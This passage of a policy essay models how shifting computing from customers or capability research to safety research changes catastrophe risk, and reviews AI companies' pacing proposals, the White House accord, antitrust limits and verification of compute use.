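where σ is how productive safety research is. Half of the learning at the starting share therefore needs no special computing. The monthly danger rises with capability and is multiplied by e^(−S), so knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Slower research gives knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the company's exposure at that level.

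In the main version, customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period. The value of the services depends on the square root of the customers' share of computing. If the company keeps the new shares constant throughout, the customers' share falls from 45% to 0.885² × 45%, or about 35%, and safety's share rises from 5% to nearly 15%. That almost triples safety computing but speeds up learning by only 36%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its computing in safety and returns to 5% halfway through, the chance falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there is less computing to give up.

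Taking the computing from capability research reduces danger by about 25% more for each point moved, but it delays the day when that research ends and its computing becomes available to customers. The cheaper source depends on how much of it customers could then use:

| After capability research ends | Danger removed per unit of lost services, if customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
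| Customers can use all the freed computing (95% of the total) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use no more than their old share (45%) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5%. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing, it is the cheaper source however much customers could use, because each point taken from a large share delays progress less. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, which suggests that slowing capability research is the cheaper option. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

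The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the model's assumptions. The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set σ so that a 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%, which assumes that safety research works well. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14%. This is the same result on a smaller scale, because the policy removes about 49% of the total danger in both cases. The main version also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues, one of Gan's fixed-share policies leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

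The comparison between customers and research is more useful than the probabilities because it doesn't depend on the starting risk. Gan also finds that a regulator choosing fixed shares loses little by not knowing how productive safety research is, but considerably more by not knowing whether that research also advances capability. The accounting problem therefore matters even if every company reports honestly.

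### What the companies have proposed

Amodei's November 2026 essay sets out five principles for a law. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators. The last two principles concern speed.

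One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help build its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a government agency could extend the wait. If a company produced a new model every 120 days, its researchers would have to use an older one for half to three quarters of the time. The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter version, in which models could not assist AI research until nine months after their training ended. Amodei would exempt safety work from the wait, which would again give companies a reason to label other research as safety work.

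Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing. His rule would block models that cross a threshold without matching improvements in safety, and he would let an agency such as CAISI choose the thresholds. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its risk assessments and tests would do much to constrain a company determined to game them.

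OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives each correct piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise, but later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions, so the other measurements Pachocki mentions would matter a great deal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named no first limit or starting date.

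Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the common limits. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says he also proposed shared norms for evaluating new models and challenging their safety cases by the time companies first use them. But the article attributes some of Pachocki's words to Altman, so this proposal may also be Pachocki's. OpenAI had published its own plan for legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors it would depend on.

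The companies have jointly signed only one of these documents, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised that each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes these four promises.

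Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in law. It sets no minimum for safety computing, as Gan observes, and no limit on pace. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own, as the factories in Gujarat did. The text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The FTC might still bring a deception case against a company that advertised these controls without having them.

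### Competition law

A stronger agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to develop products more slowly looks like one. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that the existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. The exemption reduces the damages a registered venture may owe, but it doesn't legalize an agreement to slow down.

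A safety motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts decide whether an agreement harms competition and leave Congress to decide whether competition itself is too dangerous.

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue a collective slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to prove an agreement, since companies may make similar public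 statements without one.

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination "will require government support" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to begin (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

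A broad antitrust exemption is risky because rivals can also agree to do less for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel engines, although all three had the technology to do better than the law required. AI companies with an exemption could likewise agree on a low safety minimum and promise not to exceed it.

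A law would avoid most of the antitrust trouble. Companies that obey a legal minimum aren't conspiring, and American law generally allows rivals to lobby together for rules that would restrict them all. In the meantime, companies can share safety research and each decide independently to slow down, though the race models suggest such decisions will be hard to sustain.

### Who gains and who loses

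In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent calls for safety regulation, people should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025), who invests in start-ups that compete with such companies, agrees in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all favour Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require.

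Rules with a fixed cost favour large companies. An audit costing $50 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate only the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and Amodei's proposed law would also cover only frontier companies. Such exemptions protect start-ups until they approach the frontier, where they would face the full cost. Limits on capability, by contrast, could work against the leading company, which would have to wait at a threshold while its rivals caught up.

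Trump objects that slowing down would let China win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It adds that racing ahead gains little if China can steal the result, so time spent on security might lengthen the lead. These estimates come from people who favour slowing down, and they leave little margin. If a 90-day wait delayed each new model by the full 90 days, two generations would use up six months of the lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since companies could continue the research with older models.

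Chinese state media were also hostile to Amodei's September plan, partly because it combined a slowdown with limits on China's access to chips. The Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI. This hostility makes a joint slowdown with China harder to negotiate, although the two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

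Delay also postpones any benefits the models would bring. IFP mentions faster economic growth and new cures, and says that governments shouldn't take lightly a decision to slow down. It proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies that cross one to move people and computing into safety or into wider use of existing models. The AI Futures Project's 70% customer minimum has a similar effect. Patients who need a drug that only a better model could discover would still have to wait, and Gan's model doesn't count them separately from other customers.

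Some critics think all these plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this safely, or say whether he would support a halt that included China.

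All these rules depend on someone checking how companies use their computers. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the companies, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties would be enough within the United States. An agreement with China would also need equipment that monitors data centres directly and a way to find undeclared computers. IFP wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre to develop such methods. The Project would start with a trial safety minimum of 5% to 20%, partly to work out what companies should have to publish. A trial would also show how much of their existing work companies try to count towards the minimum.
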